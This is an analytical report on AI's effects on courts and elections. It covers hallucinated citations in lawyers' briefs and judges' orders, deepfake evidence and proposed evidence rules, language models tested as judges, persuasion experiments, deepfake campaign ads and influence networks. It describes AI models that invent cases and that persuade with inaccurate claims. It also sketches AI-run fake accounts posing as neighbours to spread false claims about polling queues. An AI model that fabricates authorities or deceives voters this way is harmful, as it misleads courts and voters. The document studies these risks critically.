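Some judges have acted against individual litigants. In Minnesota, Donald Sauve sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge with a handwritten complaint, which the federal court dismissed in less than a month. Three months later, with help from ChatGPT and Claude, he submitted a typed complaint and 50 additional filings. Court staff had to read and record all of them before the court dismissed the case again. According to Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*, Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz then ordered staff to shred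 anything further from Sauve without notice.

Such an order can stop one person, but only after the judge has dealt with that person's many filings. It would do little about the first-time filers who make up much of the increase. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared there before, compared with 70% of unflagged complaints.

Several states keep lists of vexatious litigants, people who repeatedly bring meritless or harassing cases. By late 2026, California had added more than twice as many names as in all of 2022, and Texas nearly three times as many. Florida's tenfold increase is harder to interpret because the state widened its definition in 2025. These figures show that courts are using the lists more, but not whether the lists have reduced filings.

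Strict measures can also defeat good claims. An Ohio defence lawyer told Law360 about an opposing plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. The defence lawyer thought the plaintiff would have recovered something if a lawyer had brought her case.

The Fair Work Commission is adding a question about AI use to its forms. The answers could help it learn why people are filing more, but disclosing AI use does not make a document shorter. Litigants also may not answer truthfully if they expect officials to distrust AI-written claims. The commission has also tried to increase its capacity, but Hatcher says its performance has begun to slip.

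Other measures aim to resolve disputes with less work from judges. The NCSC and the American Arbitration Association have released an AI tool to help courts divert cases, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Bridget McCormack, who leads the association, says online dispute resolution settles far more cases, but she is not neutral because the association sells dispute resolution.

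Shah and Levy suggest sending more simple cases to magistrate judges or special procedures. Arbel argues that courts could preserve the gains in access even as caseloads grow, if they carefully adopted AI themselves. No published trial has yet shown that any of these proposals reduces delay without turning away good claims.

Asking litigants for less text would take fewer resources. The Washington judge said she would prefer two or three pages explaining who they are, what they want and why they should get it. She can usually identify the legal theory from the facts and the request, but pages of irrelevant law can leave her unsure what the person wants. A court could put those questions on a short form and compare reading times, dismissals and settlements with those for ordinary complaints.

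## Can courts still test evidence and reach sound judgments when AI is involved?

A court can decide a case correctly only if the precedents it relies on exist, the exhibits are genuine, and a judge has weighed both. Closing times and dismissal rates cannot show whether it decided correctly. AI can undermine all three conditions. Citations to nonexistent precedents are the best-documented problem, partly because anyone can check whether a cited case exists.

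### Invented cases and quotations

American lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. Because a language model produces plausible text, it can supply the name, reference number and wording of a decision that no court ever made. Researchers call this a hallucination. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury case in New York, lawyers cited at least six invented decisions. When the court challenged them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm, partly because they had defended the fakes instead of correcting them.

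Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects such cases from around the world in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. It had listed 1,455 on 17 May, so about five cases were added each day. In August 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported a total of nearly 250.

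Charlotin's database includes cases where a court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or implies, that someone relied on invented material. It generally leaves out cases where one side only accuses the other of doing so. It therefore misses errors that nobody noticed and errors that lawyers quietly corrected. Some of its growth may come from judges checking citations more often and readers reporting more cases. It also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI.

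Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were citations to cases that do not exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. Misdescriptions are probably more common than these figures suggest, because a clerk can discover in a minute that a case does not exist but has to read a real one to see that a brief misdescribes it. Self-represented litigants were involved in 60% of the American cases, but lawyers with access to professional research tools make the same mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Newer tools may do better.

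### Court orders withdrawn in 2025

When a lawyer cites a fake case, the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to expose it, but lawyers can't check a judge's order until the judge has issued it. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges had to withdraw orders because their staff had used AI.

On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Defence lawyers pointed out its errors three weeks later, and Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed them in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed to the defendants statements they said they had never made, quoted words that did not appear in the cited decisions, and misstated how some cases had ended. Charlotin told The Washington Times that the errors came to light when lawyers tried to cite the opinion as precedent in another case.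 An invented quotation is more dangerous in an opinion than in a brief because other courts may follow the opinion.

Judge Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, although both he and the law school prohibited it. He said his chambers had then released an early draft by mistake, before the usual review.

The other order came from Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi, who on 20 July temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in it, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. Wingate (2025) gave much the same explanation as Neals. He said a law clerk had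 used the AI search tool Perplexity to summarise public information about the case, and an early draft had gone out without the standard review.

That explanation is incomplete, because the corrected order still cited a decision that does not exist. Wingate had also removed the original order from public view, saying he did not want anyone to cite it. In October 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit said it was lucky that the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion. The appeals court cancelled Wingate's subsequent injunction and gave the case to a different judge. Its reasons included both the invented material and what it saw as his misreading of Supreme Court precedents.

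In both cases opposing lawyers caught the errors, which a tenant without a lawyer would be much less likely to notice. Courts therefore need to check orders themselves before issuing them. Neals has put his ban on AI drafting in writing. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. Wingate's measure looks more reliable because the CorMedix intern had already ignored a ban, although a printout proves only that a case exists, not that the order describes it correctly.

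The federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 allows judges and their staff to experiment with AI and suggests that they consider whether to disclose their use of it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a state judge in Oklahoma who told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two non-existent cases.

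### How a false recording passes as genuine

Checking an exhibit is harder than checking a citation, because there is no library of genuine recordings to compare it with. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an exhibit has to authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what that side claims. If that side meets this standard, the jury considers the exhibit and decides for itself whether it is genuine, even if the judge is not convinced.

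Suppose a landlord plays a voicemail in which a tenant seems to threaten him, and testifies that he recognises her voice because he has spoken to her many times. That is normally enough to authenticate the recording. But someone may have cloned her voice from a video she posted online, and the landlord could be sincere because a good clone would deceive him too. This rule is based on the assumption that a person who knows a voice can usually tell whether a recording is genuine, and voice cloning makes that assumption much less safe.

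In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a video that appeared to show a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the witness's flat voice and oddly repetitive expressions, concluded that the video was a deepfake (a realistic fabrication made with AI), and dismissed the case. The fake was poor, and a better one might have gone unnoticed, so we cannot tell from the fakes that courts have caught how many they have missed.

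Deepfakes also help people who want to deny something they really said. In *Huang v. Tesla*, the family of a driver who died in a crash wanted to question Elon Musk about his recorded statements on the safety of Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla's lawyers responded in 2023 that Musk could not remember the details and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of many deepfakes. They did not show that anyone had faked these recordings. The judge rejected the argument, saying it would let famous people avoid responsibility for what they had said.

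The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. Suggesting that a recording might be fake costs almost nothing, but proving that it is genuine may require the original device, the file's full history and an expert. A party who can't afford that proof may have to give up a genuine recording. Jurors may also discount a genuine recording simply because they have heard that fakes exist.

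### A draft rule for deepfakes

A rule that made it too easy to challenge recordings would increase the liar's dividend, but one that made it too hard would let more fakes into evidence. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a possible Rule 901(c) to address both risks. The party challenging an exhibit would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that it is a deepfake. The party offering the exhibit would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic.

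In the voicemail example, the tenant would need to offer evidence that the recording was fake, such as telephone records showing that she made no call that day. The landlord would then have to persuade the judge that the voicemail was more likely than not real, and the fact that he recognized her voice might no longer be enough. Without such evidence from the tenant, the ordinary test would apply and the jury would hear the voicemail.

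The first step would have stopped an argument like Tesla's, which relied on the general existence of deepfakes. But people without lawyers may know a recording is false and have no means of producing the first piece of evidence. Courts could reduce this problem by giving them early access to the original file and paying for an expert when a lot depends on the recording. As of May 2026, the committee had prepared the draft but not approved it. The judiciary's research centre had surveyed federal judges on whether they were encountering deepfakes, since a new rule is hard to justify if the old ones still work.

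### A proposed rule for openly machine-made evidence

Evidence can also be unreliable when nobody has faked anything. Suppose a program analyses a security video and estimates that a car was travelling at 61 miles an hour, and the other driver's lawyer offers the printout as evidence. The printout is an authentic copy of what the program produced, but the program may be bad at estimating speed. If an expert witness gave the estimate, Rule 702 would require the judge to check the method, and the other side could cross-examine the expert. A lawyer who submits the printout alone might avoid both the judge's check and the cross-examination.

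Proposed Rule 707 would let a court admit machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness only if it met the requirements of Rule 702. The version the committee put forward in May 2025 applies where Rule 702 would have covered the same evidence from a witness (Bexis, 2025). According to Stone's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*, the output would have to be based on sufficient facts or data and produced by reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The published text makes an exception for simple scientific instruments.

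The proposal attracted more than 70 written comments, many of them hostile. The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covers such evidence and that the new rule anticipates future needs instead of solving a present problem (Williams, 2026, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The Washington Legal Foundation objected that the proposal does not define a machine and that, taken literally, even a computer printout is "machine-generated evidence" (WLF, 2026). A better definition could probably fix the problem of scope. The Justice Department's objection is harder to answer without examples of judges admitting unreliable AI output because Rule 702 did not clearly apply.

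Under Rule 707, a judge could test the speed program's reliability before trial, but the jury would still hear an estimate from a program that nobody can cross-examine. For example, the other driver could not ask why it ignored the glare on the camera. Requiring a human expert would solve this, but some litigants could not afford one.

Neither proposal is in force, so federal judges must still use the existing rules. Williams, a lawyer at Proskauer, reports that in June 2026 the judiciary's senior rules committee sent Rule 707 back for revision and further study, along with the deepfake question. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) adds that the evidence committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn.

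### How judges respond to a risk score

Even with genuine evidence and real precedents, a judge can rely on AI too much or use it badly. The best experimental evidence predates language models. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that predicts whether someone who has been arrested will miss court or commit a new crime if released. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release the person without payment or demand cash bail. The researchers gave the judge the score only in randomly chosen cases.

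It is hard to measure whether the score improved decisions, because nobody can observe what a person would have done if the judge had decided differently. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the 2024 paper on the trial's method, uses the randomisation to address this problem. In an invented example with two groups of 100 people, the judge releases 70 from each group. Of those released, 14 commit a new crime when the judge decides without the score, compared with 10 when the judge has it.

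Let N be the number of people in each group of 100 who would commit a crime if released without bail. Since the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, N should be about the same in both. The judge demanded bail from N − 14 of these people without the score and N − 10 with it, so the judge correctly identified four more with the score. Of the 100 − N people who would not commit a crime, the judge released 56 without bail when the score was absent and 60 when it was present, so four fewer faced bail needlessly. N cancels out in both comparisons, so the researchers don't need to know it.

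In the real trial, however, early results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) showed that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, with signs that it made them more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky. The later paper found no improvement in accuracy, and found that replacing the judge with the score alone, or with a language model, would have made decisions less accurate.

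Judges who saw the score went against its recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, so they evidently did not accept it automatically. Their agreement in the other cases cannot all be attributed to the score, because judges who have not seen a score will often make the decision it recommends. Dyevre (2026) reviewed the wider research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

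These results are evidence against the fear that judges will defer to any machine, but they may not apply to language models. Judges have to fit a score into their own reasoning, whereas a language model can produce a complete, well-written ruling. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could be stronger when accepting the output also saves the judge a day of writing.

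### Language models as judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested what happens when a model decides a case itself. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that earlier researchers had run with 31 US federal judges, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case file came in four versions, which combined a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a lower-court ruling that followed or departed from precedent. Because the versions differ only in these two features, comparing the rulings shows how much each feature affects the decision.

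The human judges had responded to the defendant's character and hardly at all to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, much like law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked. They called it a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal rules and ignores other considerations.

A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested a newer model, GPT-5, using a different experiment that earlier researchers had run on 61 federal judges. The task was to decide which state's law should govern a claim arising from a car accident. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so in about half of cases. Models have therefore improved at applying stated rules to stated facts, and they may be more consistent than judges on this narrow task.

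*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the official exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models achieved satisfactory scores on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the part that required a written judgment. When other models marked the answers, their marks often differed from the examining committee's. The models tested are older than GPT-5's successors, so their failure is not evidence of what current models can do. It does show that a model can know legal rules without being able to write a sound judgment.

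Models also have biases that differ from human ones. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models were less swayed than people by prestige, such as an impressive job or employer, but showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to regard people as more moral because someone has wronged them. Answers also varied between models and between runs of the same model, which weakens the general claim that AI is consistent.

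A court's choice of model could affect who wins a case. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 40 models how they would have voted in 1,749 US Supreme Court cases and compared their answers with the votes of 16 justices. Some models were near the centre, and the most liberal were further left than Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. The study told the models to act as a justice and gave them brief case descriptions instead of full legal arguments, so its results are weak evidence of how they would decide a fully argued case.

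### Why consistent judges are not always better judges

A judge who follows rules more closely has the advantage of treating similar people alike. If sympathy affects rulings, a defendant who makes a bad impression may lose a case that a more likeable one would win. But rules cannot anticipate every situation. Suppose tenants have five days to answer an eviction notice, and one tenant answers on the sixth because the court's website was down. She would lose under a strict reading, but many courts let a judge excuse a late answer for good cause. A human judge who excuses her is doing what the law intends, though the ruling may look inconsistent in a table of results.

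Much of the law consists of standards that leave room for judgment. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, point out that the most common legal test of someone's behaviour is whether it was reasonable, which depends on context. An experimenter can mark a ruling as correct more confidently when a clear rule applies than when the question is how fast a reasonable person drives in fog.

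Experiments also give the model the facts, whereas a judge in a real trial has to decide whether to believe the witness. A model that applies the law perfectly to a false account will reach the wrong result. How the parties argue matters too. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) describes a method for measuring how far better advocacy can sway a model. Some models argue a case, and many others rule on identical prompts. Each judge model ends its answer with the name of the winning party, which makes results easy to compare but does not test the quality of the reasons.

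Consistency can also spread mistakes. When a hundred judges interpret a new statute separately, some will probably notice a problem, and appeal courts can choose between their readings. If all hundred relied on one model, they might make the same error, and an appeal court using that model might repeat it. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) accept that independent judges may choose AI tools for themselves, but worry about one company's product dominating the judiciary.

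### Keeping reasons open to question

A losing party needs reasons to appeal. Human judges do not always state their true reasons, and the experiments with sympathetic defendants suggest that judges sometimes do not know their true reasons themselves. Still, a judge has to defend the stated reasons under their own name, and an appeal court can hold them to those reasons. As noted earlier, a model's explanation may not match the computation behind its answer. A judge who signs a model's draft without reworking it gives the parties reasons that may have played no part in the decision.

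The risk to a court's reasoning depends on how the judge uses AI. Using it to find precedents carries little risk if someone reads each case, because the judge still has to decide what the cases mean. A judge can also ask AI for a second opinion on the ordinary meaning of a word and leave the answer open to challenge. In 2024, US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and he published the exchanges with his separate opinion. Anyone who disagreed could repeat his questions or criticise their wording. But Schneier and Sanders note that a judge may have no obligation to disclose that they consulted AI, and without disclosure nobody can check the exchange.

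Having a model draft the whole ruling saves the most time, which could matter greatly to people whose cases would otherwise wait for years. It also creates the greatest risk that the judge's review becomes a formality. The argument for it is strongest where the dispute is small, the facts are mostly in documents and the parties have genuinely agreed to it.

Arbitration, in which parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute, offers such conditions. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can correct the summary before the system drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, can change it, and must sign it.

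Letting the parties correct the summary is a useful safeguard because it exposes misunderstandings while someone can still fix them. The human review matters more than a trial judge's would, since US courts can overturn an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, and generally not because the arbitrator got the law wrong. Consent also means less when a large company puts the arbitration clause in a contract its customers cannot negotiate.

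The association could test whether the review works. It could ask arbitrators in a random half of cases to record a provisional decision before they see the AI draft, then compare how often the two groups depart from the draft. It could also give volunteer arbitrators drafts for closed cases, insert a serious mistake into some of them, such as a missed payment or a misread contract term, and count how many arbitrators catch it.

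## Do AI persuasion and fabricated media change elections?

Anyone who offers a recording in court has to produce some evidence that it is genuine, but a campaign can publish a video without doing so, and voters may have only seconds to judge it.

AI material can change an election result only if four conditions are met: people see it, they believe it or find it convincing, they vote differently or stay at home because of it, and enough of them do so to outweigh the winner's margin. People who warn about AI often treat evidence for one of these conditions as evidence for all four. Experiments leave little doubt that AI can change people's minds in conversation, but by late 2026 nobody had shown that it had changed the result of an election.

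### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The persuader was either a person or an AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

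| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 points |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had chosen the topics, prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

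The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

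In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people across 707 political issues. They found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign would therefore gain more from a conversation in the last week before an election than from one months earlier.

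### From opinions to votes

People may feel more strongly about a candidate than about a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. According to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale of preference. That is roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements.

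It is easier to move people along a scale than to change who they say they will vote for. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to a pro-Harris chatbot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after they talked to a pro-Trump one. In Canada, the increases were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. The Poilievre increase fell to 2.5 points when the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence. These figures measure stated intentions, as the researchers did not observe how anyone voted.

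AI can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

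This suggests that AI might affect turnout as well as voters' choice of candidate. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, supporters who talked to their own candidate's chatbot rated themselves two to three points more likely to vote. But signing a petition at the end of a paid survey usually takes less effort than voting, so the petition result may not carry over to turnout.

### Why a campaign cannot expect the same effect

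The experimenters paid people for their attention, but campaigns have to find voters who will talk to a chatbot about politics for several minutes. Those voters will also hear from the other side. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that people outside an experiment can ignore a source.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

Votes gained = voters × share reached × share won over × share of the effect that lasts

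Suppose a state has a million voters, and 2% of them have a full conversation with a candidate's chatbot. If it wins over a net 2.1% of those 20,000 people, as the pro-Harris chatbot did, the candidate gains 420 votes. In Lin and colleagues' study, about a third of the change in candidate preference lasted a month. If votes followed the same pattern, about 140 would remain at an election a month later. If the chatbot reached half the electorate instead, about 3,500 would remain, which could decide a very close race. On these figures, a campaign would gain far more by reaching more people than by making its chatbot slightly more persuasive.

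Research on ordinary advertising supports this caution. Aggarwal (2023) notes that survey experiments may overstate the effect of ads, because participants pay more attention than usual and researchers often measure the result immediately. An $8.9 million field experiment tested ads under real conditions during the 2020 US presidential campaign. It covered two million persuadable voters in five states, and eight months of social media ads against Trump did not change average turnout. The experiment shows that a large campaign can have little effect, but it used conventional ads, so it does not show what effect a chatbot would have.

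People also worry that AI will tailor arguments to each voter. Tailoring may help, but the larger studies give little reason to think it is AI's main advantage. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a study of 900 people in which personal data raised the odds that a participant would agree with GPT-4 by more than 80%. In the much larger 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, personalisation added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

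AI companies have less trouble reaching voters, because people come to their chatbots with questions. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) reports a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. About twice as many had already received election information through an AI search summary. One left-wing group now offers a service that tracks language models' output about candidates and recommends ways to influence it. A developer that made its assistant favour one party could reach more people than any campaign could with its own chatbot. No source here shows that a developer has done so.

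### The New Hampshire robocall

Fabricated media can influence voters without making an argument. Days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, an estimated 25,000 voters received a call that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to "save" their vote for November, although people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of a local Democratic official.

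The following month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on artificial voices in automated calls covered AI-generated voices. It later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. But in June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the state's election laws did not apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary.

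The call reached people, and some of them probably believed it, but no reliable count exists of how many stayed at home because of it. Biden was not on the ballot but won comfortably through write-in votes, so the call did not change the winner. Its best-documented effect was on officials, who had to trace the source and correct the message.

It is also uncertain how much AI added to such deceptions. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections worldwide, according to Reason's *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections* (2025). Half involved no intent to deceive. In the other half, someone could have made similar content without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, for example by hiring a voice actor. That comparison works better for a single recording than for thousands of different ones or a live conversation.

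### AI in the 2026 midterms

By 2025, American campaigns were openly publishing AI-generated images of their opponents. In Pennsylvania, the campaign of Stacy Garrity, a Republican candidate for governor, posted a picture of Governor Josh Shapiro in front of the Hollywood sign, holding a placard that read "Newsom Shapiro 2028". According to WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* (2025), some of the campaign's images could fool a casual viewer.

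The use of AI-generated political ads grew quickly before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 such ads backed by more than $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, according to Connecticut Public's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). These totals include much that was not deceptive. In Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), the project's researchers described uses ranging from realistic deepfakes to small visual improvements.

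A deepfake from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, apparently reading out social media posts from years earlier. He had written the posts but never recorded the video. Another ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Before the election, strategists and experts thought such ads were working, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), but both candidates won.

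Several analysts later concluded that the ads had not swayed voters, partly because many were too absurd to believe. A Texas programmer told Connecticut Public that an AI ad made him think the campaign did not care about what it was doing. His reaction resembles what has happened with public comments and court filings, where effort no longer works as a signal, except that here the apparent lack of effort hurt the sender.

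The election results are weak evidence about the ads' effect. A candidate who lost by six points might have lost by seven without the ads, and campaigns often spend most where they expect a close race. The Democrats' landslide matched many polls, which is evidence against a large hidden effect but doesn't rule out a small one. To measure the effect, researchers would need a comparison, such as one between similar districts where a campaign randomly chose which ones would get the ad.

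AI was widely used in the midterms, but so far nobody has shown that it affected the result. Nor has anyone shown that the foreign operations that US intelligence agencies found affected it. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, attempts by Russia, Iran and others appeared minimal overall.

### Fake accounts run by AI

A single operator can use AI to imitate a crowd. Suppose forty accounts, each with its own name and interests, join a town's online groups in the spring and chat about gardening and football. In the week before an election, they begin to mention long queues at the polls. AI agents could word each post differently, answer sceptical replies and back up one another's stories. A resident who would ignore such a claim from one stranger might believe it when forty apparent neighbours repeat it.

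Covert networks of fake accounts exist, and some use AI. CNA reports that Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, targeted American, Israeli and French elections at once in early October 2026. The security company Alethea counted more than 50 fake accounts and 150,000 posts on X, plus over 1,000 automated accounts boosting them. OpenAI reported that an Iran-linked campaign had published about 100 articles under invented names. Most of the articles were about US-Iran relations rather than the midterms.

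These reports do not show that AI agents planned and ran the networks, and an automated account may only repost on a schedule. The networks also did not necessarily find an audience. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. However, investigators are more likely to catch clumsy networks than skilful ones, so a better operation may be able to achieve more than these cases suggest.

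### Does fear of fakes lower trust?

Deepfakes may do harm even if they change no votes. Politicians can dismiss genuine recordings as fake (the liar's dividend described earlier), and voters who constantly hear about fakes may stop believing anything. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that the gradual loss of trust in institutions is a bigger threat than changed votes, and that this loss cannot be measured from election results.

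His argument is plausible and draws on his research on deepfakes in several countries, but we cannot tell from it how much trust the midterm fakes destroyed. Trust in elections also falls when politicians claim fraud without evidence, with or without AI. Some distrust is useful because voters who are suspicious of anonymous videos are better protected, but they are worse off if they also ignore the county's genuine notices. Researchers cannot separate useful from harmful distrust if their surveys cover only whether people trust what they see online.

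In February 2026, Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* warned that fakes could frighten people out of voting, and quoted the head of a company that sells deepfake detection. The midterms passed without major disruption. Officials who repeat such warnings have to consider that the warnings themselves may discourage voters, even if the fakes never appear.

### Labels and provenance marks

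Evidence is mixed on whether labelling a message as made with AI weakens it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of research, cites work in which labels reduced the impact of AI-written arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite a later finding that labels did not reduce it. Readers can judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it, which may explain the later finding. A label on a video, however, bears on whether the event shown happened, so studies of written arguments are a poor guide to the effect of labels on deepfakes.

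A label is useful only if viewers notice it and it is specific enough to show how AI was used. The Talarico ad carried the words "AI generated" in small type in a corner. An ad for a candidate for governor of Oklahoma disclosed that it used AI but not how, so viewers could not tell whether the campaign had invented a scene or improved the lighting. A label such as "This event did not happen" would be more informative.

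Provenance marks record where a file came from. A camera or editing program can attach a signed history to a picture, and an AI developer can build a hidden watermark into its model's output. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that watermarks and detectors are unreliable when someone tries to evade them, and a forger can use a model that adds no mark. Provenance is more promising for proving that a file is genuine. An election office could sign all its notices, and newsrooms could check the signature before repeating one. Voters would still need to learn that a missing signature is a reason to check, not proof of forgery, since most genuine photographs won't have one.

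### Warnings and rapid corrections

A specific advance warning, such as "We never change polling places by text message, and you can check yours on this page," protects voters against a particular deception and gives them a reliable source. A general warning like "Do not believe everything you see" gives them nothing to do and may lower their trust in real announcements. An election office could test its wording by showing residents a mix of real and false notices, then counting the false ones they believe and the real ones they reject.

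Once a fake is circulating, officials need to know who will respond and how fast. The invented polling-place case earlier showed what a response protocol might contain. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some agencies followed a strategy called "humor over rumor", publishing accurate, easily shared replies within minutes of spotting a hoax. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend building this capacity before a crisis, but caution that AI could produce hoaxes faster than even a well-prepared office can answer them.

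Officials also have to decide when to speak, because a correction can spread a rumour that few people had heard. During federal campaigns, Canada leaves this decision to a panel of senior civil servants to keep it away from ministers seeking re-election. A false voting date justifies a quick public correction even if it has reached only a few hundred people, because they may lose their vote. An insulting video of a candidate usually does not justify an official response, because the candidate can answer it.

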